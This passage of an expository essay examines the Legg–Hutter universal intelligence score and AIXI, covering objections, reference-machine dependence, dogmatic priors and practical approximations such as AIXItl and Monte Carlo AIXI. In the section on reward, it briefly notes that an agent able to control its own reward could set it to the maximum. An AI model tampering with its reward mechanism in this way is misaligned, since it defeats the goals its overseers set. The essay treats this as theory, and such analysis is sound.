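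The other environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴ in cycle k. Climbing gives nothing, but the agent slides down in the next cycle and receives the full 2⁻ᵏ for that cycle. An agent that looks one reward ahead stays at the bottom and, apart from its random actions, receives a total of 1/16. An agent that looks two rewards ahead climbs whenever it can and receives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3.

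These rankings match intuition, but the comparisons favor the definition because each improved learner can do everything its predecessor could. For agents that differ more, Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually difficult to prove which scores higher. They don't place humans on the scale. They suggest that people should do well in extremely simple environments, but that much of the brain is specialized for human senses, and that a human's score may not be far above that of some learning algorithms.

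AIXI gets the highest score by definition. The score is an agent's expected reward under the simplicity weights, which is what AIXI maximizes if it counts rewards over its whole future. Legg and Hutter are open about this connection, since they derived the score from Hutter's earlier ordering of agents, which AIXI also tops by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), whose own scale of machine intelligence is inspired by the score, also treats AIXI as the endpoint by definition. AIXI's rank is therefore not evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that the score is a good measure of intelligence. If the two agents in the table were the only possible ones, AIXI would be Agent 1, even though Agent 1 gets almost no reward in the 5-bit environment.

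Legg and Hutter also support the score by claiming that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. This claim is too strong, since Hutter had already concluded that AIXI is not self-optimizing in general.

### The objections that Legg and Hutter answered

At conferences, some people told Legg and Hutter that their definition was obviously wrong, while others said it was obviously right and already well known. The second group had a point, because the framework is ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Legg and Hutter replied that nobody had combined it with Occam's razor in this way or argued that the result should be called intelligence.

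A more technical objection uses the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. If so, there could be no general intelligence to measure. Legg and Hutter answer that their environments don't count equally, so the theorem doesn't apply. This is correct, but the answer depends on the simplicity weights, so anyone who rejects the weights can't use it. The weights also depend on the reference machine, and Legg and Hutter admit that changing it can change the relative scores of agents.

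Others objected that the universe might not be computable. Evidence for this is lacking, even in quantum theory, and Legg and Hutter point out that an uncomputable process would change little. Computable approximations would still be accurate in a huge range of situations, and an agent that handled computable environments well would probably still succeed. This reply seems sufficient for a measure of ability, which doesn't need an exact model of physics.

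The assumption that the environment gives a reward with a fixed cap is harder to defend, because the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. Legg and Hutter largely concede this. They say that in people, reward is an internal interpretation of events, such as the pain of touching something hot, and that a more accurate model would put a separate goal system between the agent and the world. They include that system in the environment for convenience. They also admit that the framework would be meaningless if an agent had complete control over its own reward, because it could set the reward to the maximum. Including the goal system in the environment is adequate for a test, where the tester produces the rewards, but for an agent acting outside a test it assumes that the agent cannot reach the mechanism that produces its reward.

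The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how an agent works if it succeeds in a huge range of environments. They say much the same about John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules to produce fluent Chinese answers. Understanding matters for their purpose only if it affects performance, and then the score already includes its effect. They treat consciousness and emotion the same way. These replies are consistent, and enough for an engineer who wants to know what a machine can do, but they don't answer Block, whose point was that behavior that seems intelligent can come from a process nobody would call intelligent.

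Researchers also disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should include limits on computing resources. Some, including Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang, define intelligence as achieving goals with limited time and resources. Legg and Hutter object that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They would measure efficiency separately. The rat example supports their view when two agents have equal ability. But their formalism also assumes that the environment waits for each action, so an agent that needs a year to decide how to avoid an approaching car scores as well as one that needs a tenth of a second.

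The score is not computable, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter defend the definition by comparing it with the definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, so in practice people apply a set of statistical tests. If those tests defined randomness, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. The comparison justifies keeping definitions and tests apart, but it doesn't show that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is the right one.

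### Must an intelligent agent want the reward?

Sternberg's definition refers to people's own goals, whereas the formula gives an agent credit only for pursuing goals that the environment sets. A bored child who doodles through an intelligence test gets a low score without being unintelligent. An examiner can often see why the score is low, but the formula counts only the reward an agent receives.

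In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) showed that an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0 if the measure treats rewards and punishments symmetrically. They let environments give rewards between −1 and 1, so that each environment has a mirror image with the signs reversed. They then chose a reference machine on which an environment and its mirror image are equally complex, and therefore have equal weights. Every program on this machine begins with a keyword that determines whether positive numbers are rewards or punishments. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in an environment and its mirror image, so its rewards in the two cancel out.

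An agent could plan brilliantly to see as many red images as possible and ignore its reward. It would score 0, the same as an agent that repeats one action forever. Under the 2007 rules, which allow no punishments, it would score above 0, but only from reward it happened to collect while seeking red images.

An agent that seeks punishment gets a negative score. Alexander and Hutter compare it to a person who answers every question wrong on a true-false IQ test, which takes as much knowledge as answering every question right. They suggest that the absolute value of the score might measure such an agent's intelligence better. This would agree more closely with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Alexander and Hutter consider both versions valid, the original score as a measure of performance and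 the absolute value as a measure of how consistently an agent can drive rewards up or down. The agent that likes red images still scores 0 when the absolute value is used.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI models only agents that maximize an external reward, and they extend it to agents that assign a utility to each possible history. To score each agent by its own goal, a tester would first have to find out its utility function, and an agent that repeats one action forever would get a perfect score if its goal were to repeat that action.

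The objection therefore refutes the claim that the formula measures the intelligence of arbitrary machines. The formula measures skill at obtaining reward, which is a fair guide to intelligence only in agents that pursue reward. The objection matters less to someone who designs an agent to seek reward and wants to know how good it is.

### Can a reward stand for any goal?

Even if an agent does pursue reward, some goals might be impossible to express as rewards. But Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" of 2004 is that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Researchers have since found conditions under which this is true.

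In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. One such task is to keep moving across a grid in the same direction, whichever direction that is. To see why a task of this kind fails, suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, chooses action A or B in each, and should choose differently in the two rooms. The acceptable policies are AB and BA. Their combined reward equals that of AA and BB, because both pairs use each action once in each room. If AB and BA both earn the maximum, AA and BB must earn it too, so the reward cannot exclude them. Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no Markov reward.

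This result does not affect Legg and Hutter's definition, because their environments can depend on the whole history. An environment can therefore reward the agent for choosing a different action from the one it chose in the previous room. One of Legg and Hutter's own environments rewards alternating actions in this way.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which reward can express a goal, where a goal is a ranking of possible histories and gambles between them. If reward may depend on the whole history, four conditions are enough, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced for rational preferences. The ranking must cover every pair of options, allowing ties, and must not go in circles. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not reverse their order. And for any three options, some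 gamble between the best and the worst must be as good as the one in the middle. A utility function then exists, and the reward in each cycle is the change in utility. If a history has utility 0.2 after one cycle and 0.7 after two, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.5. A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which governs how a preference may change when the same event comes before both options.

Some ordinary goals break these conditions. Suppose a courier firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible with at most 0.10 expected accidents. A cautious plan makes 10 deliveries with 0.10 expected accidents, and a fast plan makes 20 with 0.15, so the firm must choose the cautious plan. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the firm carries out its plan or stays closed. The cautious plan then gives 5 expected deliveries and 0.05 expected accidents, and the fast plan gives 10 and 0.075. Both are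 within the limit, so the firm prefers the fast plan. The coin toss has reversed the firm's preference, which could not happen if the firm were maximizing the expected value of a single reward. A rule that puts safety absolutely before speed breaks the condition about gambles, since no gain in speed could make up for even a tiny risk.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a single reward can cover several aims, such as satisfying hunger and thirst, if a fixed function combines them into one number. When no such function exists, several rewards may work where one doesn't. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proved that several rewards together can single out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Legg and Hutter's formula allows only one reward.

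The cap on total reward also excludes goals that depend only on the long-run average of some quantity. No finite stretch of the history affects that average, so there is never a cycle in which the environment could reward the agent for it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list average reward among eight ways of stating goals that can express more than a Markov reward can. Some of the others, such as rules about the order of events, need only memory, which Legg and Hutter's environments have, but limits on expected accidents need more than memory.

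So rewards cannot express every goal, but this weakens the score only to a limited extent. An agent must predict, explore and plan to do well across all the goals that rewards can express, and it would need the same abilities to run the courier firm.

The size of the rewards causes more trouble. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and that two reward functions express the same goal if they lead to the same preferences. But the formula adds up the numbers. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) observes that this assumes performances in different environments are comparable. In the example with two agents, halving every reward in the 3-bit environment would leave the goal and the best policy unchanged. Yet if the environment's complexity stayed at 3 bits, Agent 1 would lose its lead and both agents would score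 about 0.059. With any further reduction, Agent 2 would count as more intelligent, although neither agent had changed its behavior.

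## Does the intelligence score depend on an arbitrary choice?

The universal prior and the Legg–Hutter score both depend on a reference machine, and the theory doesn't specify which one to use. The choice is mostly harmless for Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's predictor, but it can completely determine an agent's score and how AIXI behaves, as Hutter helped to prove in 2015.

### Why a constant number of bits can matter

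The usual defense is that programs can be translated between machines. A program written for machine V also runs on machine U if an interpreter for V comes first. The interpreter has a fixed length of c bits, so an object's complexity on U is at most c bits more than its complexity on V. The same argument works in the other direction with a different interpreter. The universal priors of any two machines therefore agree up to constant factors. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that, as a result, researchers treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for every universal machine.

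The constant difference in complexity between machines hardly matters when the object is large. According to Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen's *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025), Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily, but guessed that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is negligible for a text as long as *War and Peace*. A constant is also tolerable in prediction. If a change of machine adds 300 bits to a sequence's complexity, Solomonoff's upper bound on the total error over the infinite sequence rises by about 208, and more data eventually offsets the worse start.

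The score uses the initial weights and never updates them, so nothing corrects for the choice of universal machine. A difference of 100 bits in the length of an environment's shortest program changes its weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. If translating programs from machine V to machine U adds at most c bits, an agent's score on U is at least 2⁻ᶜ times its score on V. But all scores lie between 0 and 1, so this guarantees almost nothing when c is 100.

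Changing each environment's complexity by two bits is enough to reverse the ranking in the earlier example, where Agent 1, with values of 0.9 and 0.1, scored 0.116 and Agent 2, with values of 0.5 and 0.9, scored 0.091. On a machine that swaps the complexities of 3 and 5 bits, the same behavior gives Agent 1 a score of 0.9/32 + 0.1/8, or about 0.041, and Agent 2 a score of 0.5/32 + 0.9/8, or about 0.128.

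### Hibbard's machine and his No Free Lunch theorem

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows how strongly the choice of machine can affect scores. On Hibbard's machine, the one-bit program "1" runs one environment, which can be anything he chooses. If a program starts with 21 zeros, the machine runs the rest of it as an ordinary universal machine would. Programs with 1 to 20 zeros before their first 1 never halt. The machine is still universal because it can run any ordinary program with 21 zeros added to the front. But the chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others have a combined weight of less than one millionth. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue scores close to the maximum.

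Hibbard concluded that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is constrained. He also pointed out that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score. The weights have a finite total, so those beyond some point in the list add up to very little.

Hibbard then tried a finite version of the measure, partly because the universe itself may be finite (by one estimate, it contains no more than 10⁹⁰ bits). Each environment has a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for every state and action. Environments with the same number of states count equally. He proved that if no environment returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards (1/2 if the rewards are 0 and 1).

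This is a No Free Lunch theorem, and its proof pairs environments. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, another gives 0 for that action in that state and is otherwise identical. The agent reaches the state at most once, and its experience up to then is the same in both environments, so its past gives it no information about future rewards. Hibbard argued that it is realistic to assume the agent never returns to a state, because irreversible processes prevent the physical universe from repeating itself exactly.

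Legg and Hutter had answered the original theorem by noting that their definition gives environments unequal weights. Hibbard's two results show that unequal weights are necessary but not sufficient, since his rigged machine produces them too. He proposed writing the environments as programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting a minimum and maximum program length. Short numerical programs tend to respond smoothly to actions, much as physical things do, so an agent can learn from similar cases. This is a sensible test, but it depends on a judgment about which environments matter.

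### How a prior can make AIXI follow any policy

In 2009, Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the machine, but he had no proof. He ranked the question last in importance among his open problems. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that he was wrong.

Leike and Hutter's main construction starts with an ordinary universal prior and any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always taking action A. They then define a trap environment, which gives observations and rewards with exactly the prior's probabilities as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the trap gives a reward of 0 forever. The trap can imitate the universal prior because Leike and Hutter allow environments whose probabilities a computer can only approach from below.

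The new prior gives the trap a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the ordinary weights by a small number, say 0.005. Every environment still has some weight, so the prior is universal, and it also corresponds to some universal machine. The weights add up to 0.505, so the agent assigns a probability of 0.5/0.505, or about 99%, to being in the trap.

Suppose value is scaled so that the maximum is 1, and the agent expects 0.6 from always taking A under the ordinary prior. It expects the same 0.6 under the new prior, because always taking A has the same expected value in the trap as under the ordinary prior. If it departs from A, it gets nothing in the trap and at most 1 otherwise, so it expects at most about 0.0099. The agent therefore takes A, even if B would actually give the maximum reward in every cycle.

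While the agent obeys, the trap and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, so nothing it observes can change the 99% probability it gives the trap. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. The agent may stop obeying only if it comes to expect a value of about 0.01 or less from obeying, because it then has little to lose.

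A longer horizon could lead AIXI to try B in the earlier exploration example, but it doesn't help against a dogmatic prior, because the predicted loss lasts as long as the possible gain. A very short horizon does help in one case, when AIXI is predicting bits. If it looks only one cycle ahead, it ignores later punishment and predicts well on any machine. With a longer horizon, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right and earns 1/3 per cycle, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

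Leike and Hutter also built an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles and two actions, 0 and 1. Their machine uses the first m bits of each program to decide in which cycles to flip the agent's action before the environment receives it. All patterns of flips have equal weight, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine is peculiar because all its programs are at least m bits long.

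### AIXI near the bottom of the scale

AIXI has the highest score only if the score and the agent use the same machine. If a tester fixes the machine for the score, an agent that minimizes expected reward on that machine gets the lowest possible score. A computer program can get arbitrarily close to that score by storing the minimizer's actions for enough cycles. A dogmatic prior can then make AIXI follow the stored policy, so that it maximizes expected reward under that prior but scores almost the minimum on the tester's machine.

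Choosing a machine to rig the score is even easier than choosing one to rig the agent. Suppose AIXI runs on any machine, and an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. If the score uses a machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

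Dogmatic priors can also raise an agent's score. For any policy that a computer can carry out, there is a machine on which the policy scores very close to the maximum, because AIXI acts almost identically on that machine. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that does nothing.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal holds for any choice of universal Turing machine. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the result doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

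In the two-action example with seven cycles, always taking B was not Pareto optimal, because another policy could try B once and switch to A if B gave no reward. But that example had only two environments. We can add a third in which the first B gives no reward, a second B brings a reward of 1 in each of the remaining six cycles, and switching to A gives no reward from then on. Always taking B gets a total of 6 there and the switching policy gets 0, so the switching policy is no longer at least as good in every environment.

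The general proof does this for any pair of policies. If a rival gets more reward than a given policy in some environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. A "buddy environment" replays this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other, so the rival does worse there. The environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the policy isn't.

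Together with Hibbard's construction, this implies that for any two deterministic agents that ever earn different rewards, either one can score higher, depending on the choice of machine.

Leike and Hutter went through the proposed criteria of optimality and found that none supports AIXI without relying on the choice of machine:

| Criterion | What it requires | Result over all computable environments |
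|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets it |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest weighted average reward | AIXI meets it only on its own machine |
| Self-optimization | Average reward approaches the best possible | No policy meets it |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero | No policy meets it |
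| Weak asymptotic optimality | The same shortfall, averaged over time, shrinks to zero | Another agent meets it, AIXI doesn't |

They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it might still serve as a gold standard for AI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a later paper on universal agents, also notes that AIXI will not converge to acting optimally if its prior is badly chosen.

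### Could there be a natural machine?

One reply is to allow only natural machines, since nobody would choose a dogmatic one by accident. In 2009, Hutter called finding natural machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) suggests counting the machines behind known bad priors as unnatural. This rules out those machines but doesn't provide a test for whether any other machine is natural.

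Formal requirements have not narrowed the choice of reference machine much. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's complexities never exceed any other machine's by more than a constant. Solomonoff also required that the machine be able to run any other machine's programs after a fixed prefix. Bauwens and colleagues proved that for Kolmogorov's original kind of complexity, the two requirements allow exactly the same complexity functions. The machines that meet these requirements include some whose complexities are all even and some whose complexities are all odd.

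In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a non-arbitrary way to choose a universal machine. He imagined each machine simulating others at random, with simulations more likely when they needed shorter interpreters, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines. A machine with a large share of that distribution could have been considered natural, but Müller found that no such distribution exists.

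Hutter had suggested accepting a machine if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, and one could require the reverse too. Someone would still have to choose the reference machine, and the rule would exclude less than one might hope. Leike and Hutter estimate that a dogmatic machine with a threshold of 0.01 needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the interpreter is roughly as long as a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold. The rule would therefore exclude complicated dogmas more easily than simple ones such as "always take A".

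### Learning the prior from data

Another reply is to use data to choose the machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) starts with a "hyperprior", a set of weights over all universal machines, and updates it on a collection of sequences such as documents. The update multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine gave to each document. If two machines start with equal weights and one gives every document twice the probability that the other does, its weight is 1,024 times the other's after ten documents.

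Young proves that the total excess error, compared with the true source of the documents, has a fixed limit. If the hyperprior gives the source a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is 100 bits, or an average of at most 0.1 bits per document after 1,000 documents. Young also proves that mixing the priors of all universal machines gives the prior of another universal machine. Choosing a hyperprior therefore still amounts to choosing a machine, but data can now correct a poor choice.

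That advantage is large for prediction but less certain for action. A dogmatic AIXI never collects the data that would correct it, so someone else would have to supply records of what happens after other choices. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, concedes that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It similarly suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources, then training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it.

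### Making the agent explore

Leike and Hutter attributed the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future reward has to start exploiting its beliefs early, when it knows little besides its prior, so it keeps the prior's biases. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) adds deliberate exploration and is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses.

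This is the only criterion in the table that some policies meet and others don't, regardless of the machine, but it is a poor guide to good behavior. It compares an agent with the best anyone could do from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap passes, because no agent could do better there. AIXI with a bad prior never explores, but BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which a sensible agent would avoid.

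### Should simple environments count more at all?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to weighting environments by simplicity, whichever machine is used to measure it. They call "simplicity" vague and say they know of no serious reason to think simple environments more likely to be real than complex ones. Simple and complex things exist together, they argue, since particles combine into galaxies and people into nations. They accept that simplicity can matter for a different purpose, comparing how much computation algorithms need.

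Some criteria in decision theory use no probabilities, so changing the machine can't affect their results. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. In the example with two agents, that is Agent 2, whose worst value is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for Agent 1. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each environment, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. That is also Agent 2, whose largest shortfall is 0.4, compared with 0.8 for Agent 1.

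However, neither criterion can distinguish between agents over all computable environments. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst case is 0 and maximin ranks them all equal. Minimax regret fails because of environments that give a reward of 1 only if the agent's first 20 binary actions match a particular string. There are about a million such strings, so for any agent, even a random one, there is at least one of these environments where its chance of success is at most about one in a million. Its regret there is almost 1. Longer strings bring the regret arbitrarily close to 1, so minimax regret also ranks all agents equal.

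Dominitz and Manski would avoid this by starting from a shorter list. They see intelligence largely as the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities, neither so narrow that it assumes false things nor so wide that it ignores credible information. They admit that "realistic" is also vague, so their approach moves the arbitrary choice from the weights to the list.

Averaging over infinitely many environments requires accepting part of Occam's razor, because weights with a finite total must shrink toward zero as complexity grows. This limits how far one can follow Hibbard's remark that the programs here are questions rather than answers, and that longer ones arguably deserve more weight because they are harder. But it doesn't determine the relative weights of any two particular environments, and rankings depend on those. Legg and Hutter could reply that they use the weights to favor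 agents that reason well, not to estimate how common each environment is. That reply assumes that Occam's razor is good reasoning in the environments agents actually face, which Dominitz and Manski dispute.

### What holds on every machine

Solomonoff's guarantee for prediction holds whichever universal machine is chosen, though the constant changes. AIXI inherits part of this guarantee, so even a dogmatic AIXI learns exactly how much reward it gets by following the policy its prior favors.

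Hutter's theorem about ergodic Markov decision processes also still holds, for an agent that considers only those environments and whose effective horizon grows without limit. The agent's value approaches the best possible value whatever prior weights it starts with. It can recover from any mistake in these environments, so the prior cannot give weight to a hypothesis in which a mistake is punished forever. Restricting the environments therefore removes the prior's effect on the value the agent eventually reaches, which no restriction on the universal machine has yet done.

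The score is well defined once someone chooses a reference machine. If one agent outscored another with each of several ordinary programming languages as the reference machine, that would be reasonable evidence of greater ability, even though there is always some machine that reverses the order.

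## Can AIXI or the score be approximated on real computers?

No computer can evaluate the AIXI equation or calculate an exact Legg–Hutter score. Researchers have built approximations of both, but each is less general than the original.

### AIXItl

Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each one for at most t steps per cycle. These programs are candidate agents, whereas the programs in the AIXI equation are hypotheses about the environment. Each candidate reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it would collect.

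A program could win every comparison by claiming an enormous expected reward. Hutter therefore admits a program only if a proof in a fixed system of formal logic shows that its claims never exceed its true expected reward under the universal prior. No computer can calculate that expected reward exactly, but a program can calculate a lower bound on it. If rewards are never negative, the program can simulate some possible environments for a limited time and add up the rewards found so far, each multiplied by its environment's weight. Further computation can raise this total but never lower it.

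Before its first cycle, AIXItl generates every string of a chosen length and checks whether it is a valid proof of this kind. It keeps the programs covered by valid proofs, except those longer than l bits. In each cycle, it runs these programs on the history for up to t steps. A program that has produced no output by then gets a claim of 0. AIXItl takes the action chosen by the program with the highest claim, then receives the next percept.

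Suppose three programs remain. The first recommends action A with a claimed reward of 3, the second recommends B with a claimed reward of 5, and the third recommends C with a claimed reward of 2. AIXItl takes B because it has the highest claim. It does this even if the third program would collect 8, because that program could not justify a higher claim in time.

Hutter proved that no program within the limits that has a short enough proof ever makes a higher claim than AIXItl. The theorem doesn't compare the rewards that agents actually collect, and it doesn't cover good programs whose proofs are too long or that have no proof. Hutter also noted that a different program may win in each cycle and have to continue a strategy it didn't start, which is difficult in the same way as taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

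Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps, because there are about 2ˡ programs to run. If l is 100 and t is one million, that is about 10³⁶ steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need around 40 billion years to choose one action, and 100 bits is only enough for about twelve characters of text. Checking the proofs beforehand usually takes far longer, since a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

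### A game that AIXItl might never learn

Hutter's theory separates how much data an agent needs from how much computing it needs. In his example of decrypting a message, the rule for recovering the message from the public key is short, so AIXI needs little data to learn it, but following the rule requires factoring a huge number. AIXItl has to do that factoring within its limits. The LessWrong post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game in which those limits might prevent AIXItl from learning something trivial.

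In each round, the player sees a 512-bit string and presses button 0 or button 1. The game then reveals a 256-bit string that SHA-512 turns into the first one. SHA-512 is a standard scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Button 1 pays a dollar and button 0 pays nothing. The strings don't affect the payment, so a person would soon press 1 every time.

AIXI would probably do the same. One hypothesis is that in each round the environment scrambles a random 256-bit string into a 512-bit string and rewards pressing button 1. This hypothesis needs only 256 random bits to account for each 512-bit string, so AIXI gives it more weight than hypotheses that treat all 512 bits as random. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can confirm that the latest string also comes from a 256-bit one.

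AIXItl cannot confirm this, because there are about 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit strings and the game reveals the right one only after the choice. Its programs therefore can't prove that the hypothesis fits the present round, and can't count the reward it predicts. They can instead use a hypothesis in which the present string is random and all the earlier ones followed the old rule, but this hypothesis has to specify which round is the exception. On some reference machines, a hypothesis that specifies the same round and also reverses the payment might be shorter, in which case AIXItl might press 0. The result shows that this was a mistake, but AIXItl faces the same problem with a new string in the next round.

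A commenter objected that the strings have nothing to do with the payment, so AIXItl should ignore them as noise. The author replied that when AIXItl can't prove that a string came from the scrambling function, it acts as if it had learned that the string did not, which would be a reason to think the game had changed. The post shows how the failure could happen but doesn't prove that it would. The outcome depends on the lengths of the two fallback hypotheses, and one would usually expect the version without the reversed payment to be shorter. The underlying weakness is still real, because AIXItl has no way to treat an unproved mathematical statement as probable. A person who had seen a thousand strings come from the scrambling function would expect the next one to come from it too.

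### Monte Carlo AIXI

In 2003, Hutter thought that AIXItl could be implemented directly only in toy environments, at best. He expected that removing the factor 2ˡ without losing universality would be very difficult, and suggested using a narrower set of hypotheses instead. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first practical agent based on AIXI, replacing its prediction and planning with methods that an ordinary computer could run.

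"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" adapts context tree weighting, which predicts each bit of the next percept from the most recent bits of the history. One model might look only at the last bit, while another looks at the last three bits in some cases and the last one in others. The method averages over all such models that look back no further than a fixed number of bits. It starts with more weight on simpler models and updates the weights as data arrive. Although the number of models is enormous, the average can be calculated with an amount of computation per bit proportional to the maximum number of bits the models look back.

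The agent plans by simulating a sample of possible futures. In each simulation, it repeatedly picks an action and draws a percept at random from its own predictions until it reaches the horizon. It runs more simulations of actions that have done well so far. The predictor learns from the imagined percepts during a simulation, so the agent can take into account the benefit of finding something out. After each simulation, the agent restores the predictor to its earlier state.

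One of the test games, Tiger, requires this kind of planning. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door immediately has an expected reward of −45. After listening once, opening the likelier door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent listens twice and hears the same answer, the probability that the answer is right rises to about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening that door rises to about 6.7. The agent has to discover that it should listen more than once, without knowing the rules in advance.

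The largest of the nine games was a version of Pac-Man in which the player doesn't know the maze. The agent detects walls next to it, ghosts and food in its line of sight, and the smell of nearby food. It gets 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 for each move and 50 if a ghost catches it. An exact search would have up to 2²⁶ branches per cycle, or about 2 × 10³¹ over four cycles. Veness and colleagues instead used 500 simulations per action.

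The settings show how far back and how far ahead the agent could look. Dividing the predictor's maximum length by the number of bits exchanged per cycle gives the approximate number of past cycles the agent could use.

| Game | Bits per cycle | Past cycles used | Cycles planned ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 24 | 12 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
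| Tiger | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 3 | 9 |
| Pac-Man | 26 | 4 | 4 |

Veness and colleagues compared the agent with two earlier general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ. After a learning phase with random exploration, they turned exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. Their agent matched or outperformed both programs in every game. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and U-Tree became too slow for long runs. Veness and colleagues tuned U-Tree for each game, but they had to write their own version because no public one existed.

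*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a companion paper, overstates the case when it claims that this approach can largely preserve AIXI's generality. In Pac-Man, the predictor predicts from about four past cycles, so it can't use observations from a corridor that the agent left ten cycles ago. A very short program can encode the rule that every hundredth cycle brings a reward, but none of the predictor's models can represent that rule unless something in the last few cycles indicates that the reward is coming.

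The agent also explores differently from AIXI. It plans at most 12 cycles ahead, but information often increases reward only after that, as with action B in the earlier two-action example. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take random actions, with a probability that fell over time.

### Universal agents that don't plan

Simulating futures before every action takes a lot of computing, so some researchers have looked for universal agents that don't need to do it. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which learns to predict both its environment and its own behavior. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, explain that Self-AIXI estimates the reward that would follow each possible next action if it then kept acting as it usually does, and takes the action with the highest estimate. AIXI instead assumes that all its later actions will be the best available,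 so it has to search for them.

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, also drops the model of the environment. It predicts directly from the history how much total reward will follow each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. Most practical reinforcement learning is "model-free" in this sense, but all the earlier universal agents with proofs of optimality used a model. The agent can calculate the total reward over, say, the next 12 cycles only after those cycles have passed, so AIQI uses several predictors, each of which learns from totals at regularly spaced points in the history.

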